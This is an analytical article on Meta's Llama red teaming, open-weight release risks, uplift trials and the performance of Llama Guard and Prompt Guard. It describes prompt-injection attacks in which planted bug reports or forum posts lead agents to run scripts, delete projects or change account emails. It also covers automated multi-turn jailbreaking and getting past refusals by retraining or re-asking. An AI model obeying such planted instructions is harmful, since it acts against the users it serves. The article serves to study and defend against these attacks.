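# Aaron Grattafiori and the security risks of open-weight Llama releases

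## Grattafiori's role and Meta's case for open weights

Aaron Grattafiori is a computer security researcher who led AI red teaming at Meta while the company was publishing its Llama language models for anyone to download. Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find harmful behaviour before others do. Security teams did this to computer networks long before language models, and Grattafiori also started with conventional systems. According to InfoconDB's *Aaron Grattafiori / dyn*, a speaker biography from his Meta years ("dyn" is his handle), he was a principal consultant at the security firm NCC Group, where he tested clients' applications and networks. He then spent more than six years leading Meta's conventional red team, which simulated insider threats, ransomware and attacks through suppliers, before he moved on to AI models. By August 2025 he was on the AI Red Team at the chipmaker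 NVIDIA, according to *From Prompts to Pwns*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference (Lynch and Harang, 2025). Handelman (2026), in *[un]prompted 2026*, gives his title there as principal offensive AI security researcher.

Grattafiori has been involved in Llama since at least July 2023, when the Llama 2 paper listed him among the organisers of its red team. Most readers know his name from the Llama 3 paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which is usually cited as "Grattafiori et al." He is listed first because the paper orders its more than five hundred authors alphabetically by first name within each group of contributors, not because he was the lead author. Older citations read "Dubey et al.", after Abhimanyu Dubey, who was listed first in the original version.

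Two other sources show more directly what Grattafiori did. *Taming the Beast* (Pavlova and Evtimov, 2024) was a 45-minute talk that he gave with Pavlova, Evtimov and Joanna Bitton at the hacker conference DEF CON 32 on 9 August 2024, on how Meta's core AI red team had attacked Llama 3. Its abstract lists the team's methods for finding new risks, its automated attacks, its work on cyber-attacks and national security threats, and a discussion of which lessons from decades of security practice apply to AI. Two months later, *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) described a program that holds adversarial conversations with a model under test. Grattafiori is the last of the paper's ten authors and shares credit with Evtimov for advising the work.

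A search found no statement by Grattafiori on whether companies should publish model weights. It also found no transcript of the DEF CON talk, and the talk's abstract doesn't raise the question. The arguments for open release that follow are Meta's, and his job there is not evidence that he shares them.

### What a developer gives up

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish them as open weights. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, explains that anyone can then download, inspect and modify the model, instead of having to use it through Meta's products or its API, the connection by which outside programs call a company's servers. Meta usually calls this "open source", but "open weights" is more exact because a company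 can publish the weights without publishing its training data.

A developer can't control copies of a model on other people's computers the way it can control a model on its own servers. On its own servers, it can monitor traffic, notice someone working towards a break-in or a weapon, and ban that person's account. If a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets the model to answer requests it would normally refuse) starts to circulate, the developer can change the model or its filters for every user. If the problems are serious enough, it can recall the model.

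Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, its 2026 rules for deciding when a model is safe to release, lists protections that a deployed model may have: classifiers on inputs and outputs, strict rate limits, abuse monitoring, identity controls and logging. Once the weights are public, whoever runs the model decides whether to use each of these protections. A licence can forbid misuse, and a website can take down its copy of the files, but neither can stop someone from misusing a copy they already have.

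In the summer of 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta that it seemed to have given bad actors a powerful tool without much forethought. In his executive order on AI that October, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to examine widely available model weights. GZERO Media quotes the order's warning about "the removal of safeguards within the model". Biden also acknowledged in the order that open weights could bring substantial benefits to innovation.

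### Meta's four premises

Meta never set out its security case as a single argument. Its posts from 2023 to 2025 contain four claims that together make one.

One of Meta's arguments for open weights is that it tested the models and found little added risk. In a letter published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described red teaming before release as a way to learn whether a model could do meaningful harm. He argued that because models learn from information already on the internet, the first question should be whether a model can do more harm than information anyone can quickly find with a search engine.

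A test with this baseline measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with existing tools such as web search. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what other available models and tools already allow. If novices complete 20% of the steps of a dangerous task with a search engine and 30% with a new model, the uplift is ten percentage points. But if they can already reach 30% with a rival's model that anyone can download, the new release adds almost no danger, even though its uplift over search is still ten points. A test against web search alone therefore can't establish the marginal risk, and a model with low marginal risk can still be dangerous.

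Meta also argues that it gives developers safeguards along with its models. *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* came out in December 2023, after Llama models had been downloaded more than 100 million times. It announced free tools, including tests for insecure code and Llama Guard, a separate model that checks a language model's inputs and outputs. The name mixes red and blue, which stand for attackers and defenders in security, because Meta held that reducing risk takes both. The post recommends that developers filter all inputs and outputs according to the needs of their application, but nothing in the weights enforces this.

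Meta also argued that outside scrutiny makes open models safer. Geek News Central's *Mark Zuckerberg Argues That ‘Open Source AI’ Is The Path Forward* (2024) reproduces a Meta post from the day of the letter, in which the company expects openness to "lead to more safe AI outcomes across society". In the letter, Zuckerberg based this argument on software, where open code has a good security record because many people can inspect it. He made the point again two years later in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, explaining more fully that more people find the flaws, more people harden the systems, and everyone can easily upgrade to the latest secure version.

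The comparison with open-source software holds well for finding flaws, because researchers with the weights can run experiments that no API allows. It is weaker for repairing them. A software bug can usually be patched with a few lines, while a model that is vulnerable to a certain kind of prompt may need more training, which may not protect it against the next one. The comparison is weaker still for upgrades, because a hospital wants the latest secure version of its software, while someone who values a model for its flaw will keep the old copy.

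The last claim, that attackers gain little over what they could get anyway, is partly about states. In a passage of the 2024 letter that Hasnain reproduces in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg rejects closing American models to keep them from China. He expects this to fail because a model that fits on a thumb drive is fairly easy to steal, and most technology companies are far from able to prevent it. That may well be right about an intelligence service, but it doesn't apply to a fraudster or a small extremist group, who can download a released model but can't break into a data centre to steal one.

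The letter also argued that larger institutions running the same open models on far more computing power would keep people like that in check. Meta's 2026 essay builds a philosophy on this idea. It argues that one person with a superhuman ability to break into computers would make everybody else less safe, but that if everybody has the ability, defenders will use it to repair their systems. This assumes that defenders patch about as fast as attackers strike, even in all the small organisations with no security staff, and the essay doesn't show that they do. Zuckerberg is more cautious about biological weapons. He says there are few precedents to go on, and that Meta should change its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear.

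### The deployer and the downloader

These claims answer two different worries, and it is easy to credit evidence about one of them to the other.

A bank that builds a customer assistant on Llama has to protect it from outsiders who want it to misbehave. Besides typing in jailbreaks, they can use prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the model reads so that it follows them as if the user had given them. Lynch and Harang, Grattafiori's colleagues at NVIDIA, described such an attack on coding assistants. The attacker puts a malicious script online, then files a bug report on a public software project telling readers to download and run it. When a developer later asks the assistant to help with the project's open issues, it fetches the report and may treat the text as instructions, running the script on the developer's machine. Lynch and Harang advise assuming that such injections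 will succeed and limiting what the assistant can do. The developer, like the bank, wants the model to be protected and will install any safeguards that work.

The other worry is a person who downloads the model because he wants the dangerous output. He has no reason to install Llama Guard, and because he runs the model himself, he has no account that Meta could ban. If the model refuses his requests, he can train it further until it stops refusing.

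Zuckerberg's letter distinguished unintentional from intentional harm, which is similar to, but not the same as, distinguishing by who controls the copy, and control is what matters for open weights. A prompt injection against the bank is intentional, yet the party running the model wants protection from it. Meta's framework comes close to distinguishing by control in its instructions for testing safeguards. Meta tests a model behind an API against adversaries who can only send prompts, and for open weights it adds adversaries who can change the model's behaviour through continued training.

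Free filters and public scrutiny help the bank a good deal but do almost nothing against the downloader. For him, Meta's case has to rest on its other two claims, that tests found the model could give him little help and that he could get the same help elsewhere. Red teaming can inform either concern, depending on what it measures. Trying to get past a model's refusals shows how well the model would hold up when the bank uses it, while measuring what people can do with a model that refuses nothing provides evidence about the downloader.

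### What Meta releases now

Meta's practice has shifted since the 2024 letter. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). On 8 April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, as a proprietary system, although Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg promised open models later in the same family.

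Meta released the scaling framework the same day, according to its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The framework sorts models into three levels of catastrophic risk before safeguards: moderate or lower, high, and critical. Meta can release a model rated high only if it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. For cybersecurity, the sorting starts with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice target to find a hidden string. A model that scores at least 75% in any category, with ten attempts per exercise, is provisionally rated high and moves on to harder tests, such as getting through a defended corporate network without setting off an alarm. If Meta is considering publishing the weights, its testers also finetune the model first to see how capable an outsider could make it.

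In principle, this makes open release harder than API access. Meta could offer a model rated high risk through an API with filters and monitoring, but to publish the model's weights, it would need a safeguard that survives retraining.

The framework also defines added risk more strictly than the 2024 letter in at least one place. It covers a catastrophe only if it is "net new", which Meta defines as something nobody could bring about with existing tools *and without general-purpose AI*. Under that wording, a rival's chatbot doesn't count as an existing tool. But the framework still compares each model with similar ones from other companies and reserves part of the critical level for models that would "uniquely enable" an attack, so it keeps some of the argument from alternatives.

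Meta resumed open releases in August 2026, when Zuckerberg launched Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough for a laptop. In his accompanying essay, he said Meta would release "some" open models and would give its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. Nolan reads the return to openness partly as an attempt to regain momentum after Meta's models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. In September, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company would not say whether it would open the weights.

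Meta made its large release on 15 October 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) offers an 816-billion-parameter model for download under a licence with limited commercial terms. The model is the open version of Muse Spark 1.2 and runs on two desktop computers. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced finetuning tools for it the same day. Meta gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be public, and reported that it met the release thresholds of a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", which seems to be a successor to the April document or a new name for it. Meta put the detailed results in the model card but had yet to publish the full evaluation report when it released the weights.

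For this model, the argument from alternatives is fairly strong. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, counts more than twenty Chinese open-weight models that beat the best Western ones other than Muse Spark Open and Beam, another new American model. Even with those two included, he ranks the American models behind the Chinese ones. Anyone who wanted a capable model to misuse could get one before Meta's October release. But every laboratory can make this argument by pointing to the others, and each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next.

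Meta does not apply its case for open weights to its most advanced models. Three days before releasing Muse Spark Open, it introduced Muse Wonder, a stronger model that it offers through an API (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Alexandr Wang, whom Meta brought in from Scale AI for its Superintelligence Labs, told Bloomberg that the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). In July 2024, by contrast, Meta released the weights of its largest model at the time as part of Llama 3.1.

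## What testing before release found

Before releasing Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Meta tried to get the models to comply with requests they should refuse, and measured how much they could help an attacker. The refusal tests matter mainly to deployers, while the measurements of help to attackers are more relevant to the risk from people who download the weights to misuse them.

### Attacks by hand

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a red team with experts in cybersecurity, responsible AI and adversarial machine learning, the study of how to deliberately make models fail. Others worked in "integrity", the industry's word for fighting abuse on a platform, some of whom knew the languages and problems of particular countries. Outside specialists helped with the most serious risks. Evtimov was the technical lead for red teaming Llama 3, according to the programme for Pavlova and Evtimov's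 talk.

The team worked in rounds, attacking one capability at a time and then several together. Meta used the team's findings to improve its safety training data, so that the next version would refuse such attacks, and the internal benchmarks that tested whether it did. Those benchmarks grew to more than 4,000 prompts for each capability or language. They include harmless prompts that only sound suspicious, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

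Long conversations produced more harmful answers than single questions did. Once a model had started giving harmful answers, it could be hard to make it stop, and the team expected this to happen more often as models handled longer texts. Mixing languages in one conversation also made the model less likely to refuse. So did using a language with little safety training data, although the model often wrote such languages too badly to be much help to an attacker. Early versions that could use tools such as web search sometimes carried out a harmful request when it came with harmless ones.

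The paper gives no success rates for these attacks, so it's hard to tell how much the retraining helped. It gives more detail about one published attack, which fills a long conversation with examples of a model misbehaving. Meta trained Llama 3 on examples of safe behaviour in that situation and reports that this effectively neutralised the attack, even with 256 examples of misbehaviour. But Meta also acknowledges that no testing can find every risk, and that skilled red teamers may still get harmful content out of the model.

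The team concentrated on attacks made through prompts, which it considered closest to what people would do in the real world. That focus makes sense for a chatbot on a company's servers, but with open weights it leaves out anyone who retrains the model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warns alongside its own jailbreak tests of GLM-5.2, a 2026 open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists prompts.

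### GOAT

Testing by hand is slow and expensive, so the team automated the attacks it already understood and left people free to look for new ones. GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester) uses one language model to attack another. As Pavlova and colleagues describe it, the attacker starts with a harmful goal and plain-language descriptions of seven known techniques. On each turn, it reads the target's latest reply, notes the conversation's progress, plans how to get closer to the goal, and writes the next message. The program sends the target only that message, so the target's input looks like an ordinary conversation. After up to five turns, another model judges whether any of the target's replies was unsafe.

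The attacker is a "helpful-only" model, trained to do what the user asks even if the request is unsafe. It has no special training in red teaming, so a tester can add a new technique just by describing it.

Pavlova and colleagues ran GOAT on 100 harmful goals from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. They reported ASR@10, the share of goals for which at least one of ten attempts succeeded. In the version of their paper published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, ASR@10 was 96% for Llama 3.1 8B (the smallest of the family, with eight billion parameters), 91% for the 70B model and 94% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

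Counting a single success in ten attempts as a failure of the model can make a moderately vulnerable model look defenceless. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, all ten fail with probability (1 − *p*)^10. Setting this to 4% gives a *p* of about 27.5%, so a model that resisted nearly three attempts out of four would still score 96%.

Llama 3.1 8B did worse than that. In the 2024 preprint, attacks succeeded 59.6% of the time with one conversation and 96.5% with ten. If every goal had been equally easy, ten conversations would have succeeded 99.99% of the time. The real figure is lower because some goals were harder than others, and a few were not achieved in any of the ten attempts.

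In the preprint's tests, attacks also succeeded more often against newer Llama models. A single conversation succeeded 31% of the time against Llama 2 7B, 45% against Llama 3 8B and 60% against Llama 3.1 8B. Part of this may come from the test, since Llama 2 can run out of room for text before an attack develops. Meta was also trying to make Llama 3 refuse fewer harmless requests. Still, these figures are no evidence that years of red teaming had made Llama more resistant to such attacks. Pavlova and colleagues believe that training on conversations like GOAT's can fix the weaknesses, but the preprint reports no experiment testing this.

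GPT-4o's score suggests that Llama's refusals weren't unusually weak, and that keeping weights private doesn't by itself strengthen a model's refusals. This helps Meta's case a little, because someone who wanted such answers in 2024 could also have got them from a closed model. But OpenAI could act against such users and fix its model, which Meta couldn't do for downloaded copies of Llama.

A high score also doesn't mean that the answers were dangerous. The successes the preprint quotes include a poem glorifying the Nazi party and a letter deploring a friend's interracial marriage. These are vile, but they wouldn't help anyone break into a network or make a weapon. Meta needed different tests to find out whether Llama could help with those tasks.

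### Cyberattacks

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's cybersecurity tests and was published on the day Meta released Llama 3.1. Grattafiori is not an author, although his team promised to discuss Meta's cyber benchmarks in its DEF CON talk.

In one test, Llama 3 tried to carry out the stages of a ransomware attack on its own. It worked from one virtual machine against another with known vulnerabilities, writing each command after receiving the output of the last. It was good at finding the target's open ports and services, and it sometimes identified a weakness, but every attempt to exploit one failed. The Llama 3 paper reports 20 runs for the 70B model and 23 for the largest, the 405B, while Wan and colleagues mention 85 runs in all.

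Wan and colleagues gave the models only simple instructions in these runs. They didn't try more advanced prompting, finetuning or software that helps a model plan and use tools, and they acknowledge that an attacker who did might succeed more often. On a separate set of small hacking puzzles built from toy programs, Llama 3 405B beat every other model they tested and scored about 22% higher than GPT-4 Turbo.

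In a phishing test, Llama 3 tried to trick simulated victims, played by another language model, into compromising their security. Human graders rated the 405B model's persuasion at 2.62 out of 5, against 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo. The testers used helpful-only versions of Llama 3 for this test so that refusals wouldn't hide what it could do. This was the right choice for an open release, because those versions are closer to what a downloader has after removing the refusals.

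For the largest cyber test, an uplift trial, Meta recruited 62 of its employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with technical jobs but no such expertise. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge using only the internet, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama 3 405B. The testers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed.

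With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each, while experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither difference was statistically significant, so both could be due to chance. No novice finished either challenge, even with the model's help.

Everyone worked without the model first, so the novices' gain may partly come from an hour's practice. Meta could have controlled for this by giving half the volunteers the model in the first hour. Other problems could have hidden a benefit from the model. Some volunteers had meetings scheduled during the second challenge, and some didn't like to interrupt the model's long answers.

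The sample was also too small for how widely the volunteers' results varied, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they could detect only large effects. Their trial is fairly good evidence that Llama 3 didn't turn beginners into competent hackers within an hour, but it can't distinguish a real 22% improvement from none. The Llama 3 paper's phrase "insignificant uplift" is easy to misread as proof that there was no uplift.

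The volunteers' model may also have refused some requests. Wan and colleagues specify a helpful-only model for the phishing test but not for this trial. In a sample exchange, the model lists known weaknesses of a printer, so it didn't refuse everything. But if it was the ordinary release version, the volunteers may have had less help than a downloader could get by retraining it.

### Chemical and biological weapons

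Meta's other uplift trial asked two-person teams to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack in six hours. Some teams had no formal scientific training, and others had some training and practical experience. Control teams could use the internet, and the remaining teams could also use Llama 3, connected to web search, tools for running code and a library of hundreds of relevant papers. Experts then scored each plan for scientific accuracy, detail, chance of avoiding detection and likelihood of success.

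The plans made with Llama were not significantly better, either across all the teams or when Meta separated the results by model and type of weapon. Meta concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

This design avoids the practice problem, because each team worked under only one condition. The extra tools also gave the model a fair chance to be useful. However, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't give the number of teams, the scores or the size of the difference. It mentions a calculation showing that the sample was large enough, but without the numbers, an outsider can't tell how large a benefit the trial could have missed. The paper also doesn't report whether the model would refuse to help with such a plan. If the model did refuse, the trial measured the help available from Llama with its refusals in place, and someone with the weights can change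 that behavior.

A written plan also doesn't show whether anyone could carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

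Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

The trial doesn't rule out a benefit from the models. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model fitted afterwards to all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, and with so few completions they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

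Despite these limits, the result makes Meta's finding more believable. If the leading models of mid-2025 gave novices only modest help in the laboratory, Llama 3.1 probably didn't give them much a year earlier. The trial is weaker evidence about people with practical laboratory experience, because Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on work in the main techniques. They also warn against treating their result as a worst case, since newer models and specialised biology tools may help more.

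### Open-weight models in 2026

The best open-weight models now provide more than "little uplift" in cybersecurity. The recent evidence comes mostly from Chinese models, which by mid-2026 could do much of what Llama 3 had failed to do.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. The models' safeguards barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again.

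AISI also runs the models against a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and promised to publish its weights. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The best closed American models averaged 28.5 steps.

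The simulated network is easier to attack than a real one because its designers built in a route for the attack, gave the model initial access and left out defenders who might notice it. Even so, the two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, went further. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that it could build complete working exploits without human help, and that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models and has an interest in showing that open ones are dangerous. But others who tested GLM-5.3 also found it unusually capable. The security firm Irregular had it attempt 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at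 least once, the best result the firm had seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry also ranks it first among open-weight models on a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

These tests measure what a model can do on its own, while Meta's trial measured how much a model improved a person's work. But the more of an attack a model can do by itself, the less skill its user needs. The novices in Meta's trial had to do the hacking themselves with advice from Llama 3, and they got stuck. A novice with GLM-5.3 may be able to leave most of the work to the model.

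Defenders can use the same abilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests. Open-weight models let investigators avoid safeguards that don't distinguish them from intruders.

None of this is evidence about a Llama model, and AISI cautions that its results don't extend beyond cybersecurity. But the findings do mean Meta can't use the 2024 trials to show that a model as capable as Muse Spark Open is safe to release. Meta needs to run new tests or argue that the Chinese models had already given attackers the same abilities.

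The new capabilities also challenge Meta's argument that openness helps everyone upgrade to safer software. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but hadn't yet reached users. The model used the fixes to work out how to attack the flaws they repaired, and built working exploits for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each. The attack needed only one click from the victim. Even someone who installed every update on the day it came out would have been exposed, because the attack could be ready before the update was.

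## How well the safeguards shipped with Llama work

Red teaming showed that Llama's trained refusals often fail, so anyone building a product on it needs further protection. Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) introduced tools for both attack and defence: CyberSecEval, the first version of Meta's cybersecurity tests, and the Llama Guard filter. Defenders need to know which attacks get through to build a filter and check that it works. Meta later tested Prompt Guard, its filter against hidden instructions, on attacks from CyberSecEval.

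### One request through the filters

Suppose a company runs a programming assistant on Llama, with all the filters that Meta released with Llama 3.1 in 2024 installed. An employee asks the assistant to write a script based on a supplier's web page.

Prompt Guard processes the employee's message and the web page first. Meta made this small classifier, which has 86 million parameters, by finetuning an existing multilingual text model on examples of attacks. It checks the message for jailbreaks and the page for prompt injections, whatever their subject. If the page contained text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, Prompt Guard should flag it even if the new instructions were harmless.

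Llama Guard then checks the subject of the employee's request. Hakan Inan and colleagues at Meta built the first version in 2023. Meta made the third version by finetuning Llama 3 8B to recognise 13 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to false information about elections, as well as attempts to abuse tools that run code. The training data combined the original English data with new data covering other languages and tool use. To get enough harmful answers to train on, Meta prompted language models not to refuse. It used Llama 3 to label the answers, and both people and Llama 3 to clean up the data.

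The filter outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the categories involved. Developers can rewrite the categories, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, which covers the current version. A clinic, for example, might need to relax the default rule against specialised medical advice.

If the request passes, Llama writes the script and Llama Guard checks the answer together with the request. Code Shield then searches the script for known insecure patterns, such as an outdated way of protecting passwords. Daniel Vaughan's *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026) reports a test on labelled examples in which 96% of Code Shield's warnings were correct and it found 79% of the insecure code. Code Shield protects the company from careless code, but it wouldn't do much against someone who wants malware, because malware can be well written.

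### What the filters catch and what they cost

The Llama 3 paper evaluates Llama Guard by its effect on the model's violation rate and false refusal rate. The violation rate is the share of adversarial prompts that the model answers in a way that breaks the safety policy, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts it declines. Reducing one tends to raise the other, and Meta faced the same tradeoff when it trained the model itself to refuse. The 8B model needed a larger proportion of safety examples than the 70B model to become about as safe.

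Llama Guard 3 reduced violations by 65% on average across Meta's benchmarks. In English, with the filter checking both inputs and outputs, violations fell by 86%, but false refusals rose by 102%. These changes are relative to the model's rates without the filter, so their practical effect depends on those rates. For example, if a model had 10% violations and 5% false refusals without the filter, it would have 1.4% violations and 10.1% false refusals with it.

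Most people who use a product aren't attacking it, so the increase in wrongful refusals matters more than it first appears. If 100 of every 10,000 requests were adversarial, the filter would, at these rates, prevent about nine harmful answers and wrongly refuse about 500 more harmless requests. The actual increase should be smaller, because Meta deliberately included harmless prompts that sound suspicious in its test, and ordinary requests seldom do.

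Checking only the outputs seems to be a better trade-off. In English, it reduced violations by 75% and raised false refusals by 25%. In the same example, it would prevent between seven and eight harmful answers but cause about 125 extra refusals. Checking the inputs as well would stop roughly one more harmful answer for every 380 additional refusals. That might be worthwhile for a children's tutor, but probably not for a tool that summarises contracts. Meta still recommends filtering both inputs and outputs.

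The filter worked less well in the other languages Meta tested. With both checks on, violations fell by 77% in German but only 48% in Italian. Results in English also varied by subject, from a 59% reduction for child sexual exploitation to 100% for defamation. The reported change for "indiscriminate weapons" was 0%, but that doesn't by itself show that the filter failed, because the model may have given no harmful answers on weapons to begin with.

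Prompt Guard caught more than 99% of attacks drawn from the same sources as its training data. It caught 71.4% of the indirect injections from CyberSecEval, while flagging 1% of harmless text. Prompt injections succeeded against Llama 3 405B 21.7% of the time in a separate test. If the injections that Prompt Guard misses are as effective as the rest, about 6% would get past both the filter and the model (0.286 × 0.217), though an attacker who can keep trying needs only one to work.

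Meta ran the Llama Guard tests on its own private benchmarks. It acknowledges that outsiders can't reproduce the results, and it doesn't name the competing models in its comparisons.

### Newer filters and outside tests

Meta's later releases suggest that these scores depend heavily on the test. In April 2025, it released Llama Guard 4, Prompt Guard 2 and LlamaFirewall, according to Meta's *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025). Llama Guard 4 can also check images. According to Hugging Face, Meta made it by cutting down a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, and training what remained as a filter.

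Meta's model card, which NVIDIA reproduces, reports that Llama Guard 4 catches 69% of harmful English answers and wrongly flags 11% of safe ones. According to the card, these rates are four and three points better than Llama Guard 3's, which implies that Llama Guard 3 caught about 65% and wrongly flagged about 14%. In the 2024 paper, however, Llama Guard 3 caught 93% and wrongly flagged 4%. The newer test gives every category of harm equal weight, which may explain some of the difference. In seven other languages, Llama Guard 4 caught 43% of harmful answers, slightly fewer than Llama Guard 3.

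Outside researchers defeated the first Prompt Guard, and Meta patched it. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* later reported that, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the original caught 21.2% of attacks in a new test, while the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5%.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, independently tested both generations and a dozen other detectors. Liu ran the correct steps for tasks in two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without any language model. This produced the emails, bank records and other text that an assistant would normally read, all of it certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks and ran the same steps again. A third benchmark, BIPIA, hides instructions in emails, tables and code.

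| Filter | Harmless AgentDojo text flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped by false alarms | Injections caught, AgentDojo | Injections caught, τ-bench | Injections caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |

The first two columns use each filter's default setting, and the others use a setting that allows 1% false alarms. Meta had reported that the first Prompt Guard caught 71.4% of indirect injections at a 1% false alarm rate, far more than it caught on any of Liu's benchmarks. At its default setting, the first Prompt Guard would also have interrupted more than half of the AgentDojo tasks with no attacker present.

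Prompt Guard 2 is an improvement. It rarely interferes with legitimate use, and it stops most of the injections in the two benchmarks for tool-using assistants. Its poor result on BIPIA is somewhat less worrying than it looks, because some of that benchmark's injections are only requests for an unrelated, harmless task. Still, a company that chose the filter for its 97.5% score would get less protection than it expected.

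Other tests also found large differences between kinds of attack. *WAInjectBench*, a 2025 comparison of detectors for web agents, found that they performed well on explicit attacks but poorly on subtle ones. Promptfoo's *LLM Guardrail Benchmark Lies*, a security vendor's summary of other researchers' work, reports detection rates as low as 7% to 37% for Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 on indirect injections and attacks through tools. One reason is that Llama Guard 3 accepts only messages from a user or an assistant, so it raises an error when a developer gives it a tool's output in the proper format.

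*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that is meant to catch some of the attacks a single filter misses. It combines Prompt Guard 2 and Code Shield with a language model that reads an agent's reasoning and checks whether the agent is still pursuing the user's goal. If an injection gets past Prompt Guard, this model may still detect it when the agent starts planning to forward someone's emails, for example. Daniel Vaughan reports that the whole system reduced the rate of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. Grattafiori is not among the paper's 18 authors, several of whom had also worked on Meta's cyberattack tests for Llama 3.

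All these tests used fixed attacks. Liu treats the detection rates as upper limits, because an attacker who knows which filter a company uses can adapt to it. Meta's filters are easier to adapt to than most, since anyone can download them and practise in private until an attack gets through. That openness also let Liu find their weaknesses. Liu couldn't include closed commercial detectors in the comparison, so customers of those detectors have less independent evidence of how well they work.

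### WASP

Grattafiori's published work on this problem concerns the attacks. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025), on which he is the third of five authors, presents a benchmark that tests whether a malicious user of an ordinary website can take over an AI agent that visits it. The attacker can do only what any member of the site can, such as write a post or a comment, and must achieve something harmful to succeed. Earlier tests often let the attacker control the whole site, or counted an attack as successful if the agent printed a silly phrase.

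The researchers set up working copies of GitLab, where programmers share code, and of the forum Reddit. They gave the agent an easy task, such as commenting on a post, and planted a message claiming that the agent must first do something else. The 21 attacker goals included deleting the user's project and changing the email address on the user's account. The researchers tested each goal with two user tasks and two ways of writing the planted message, for a total of 84 tests.

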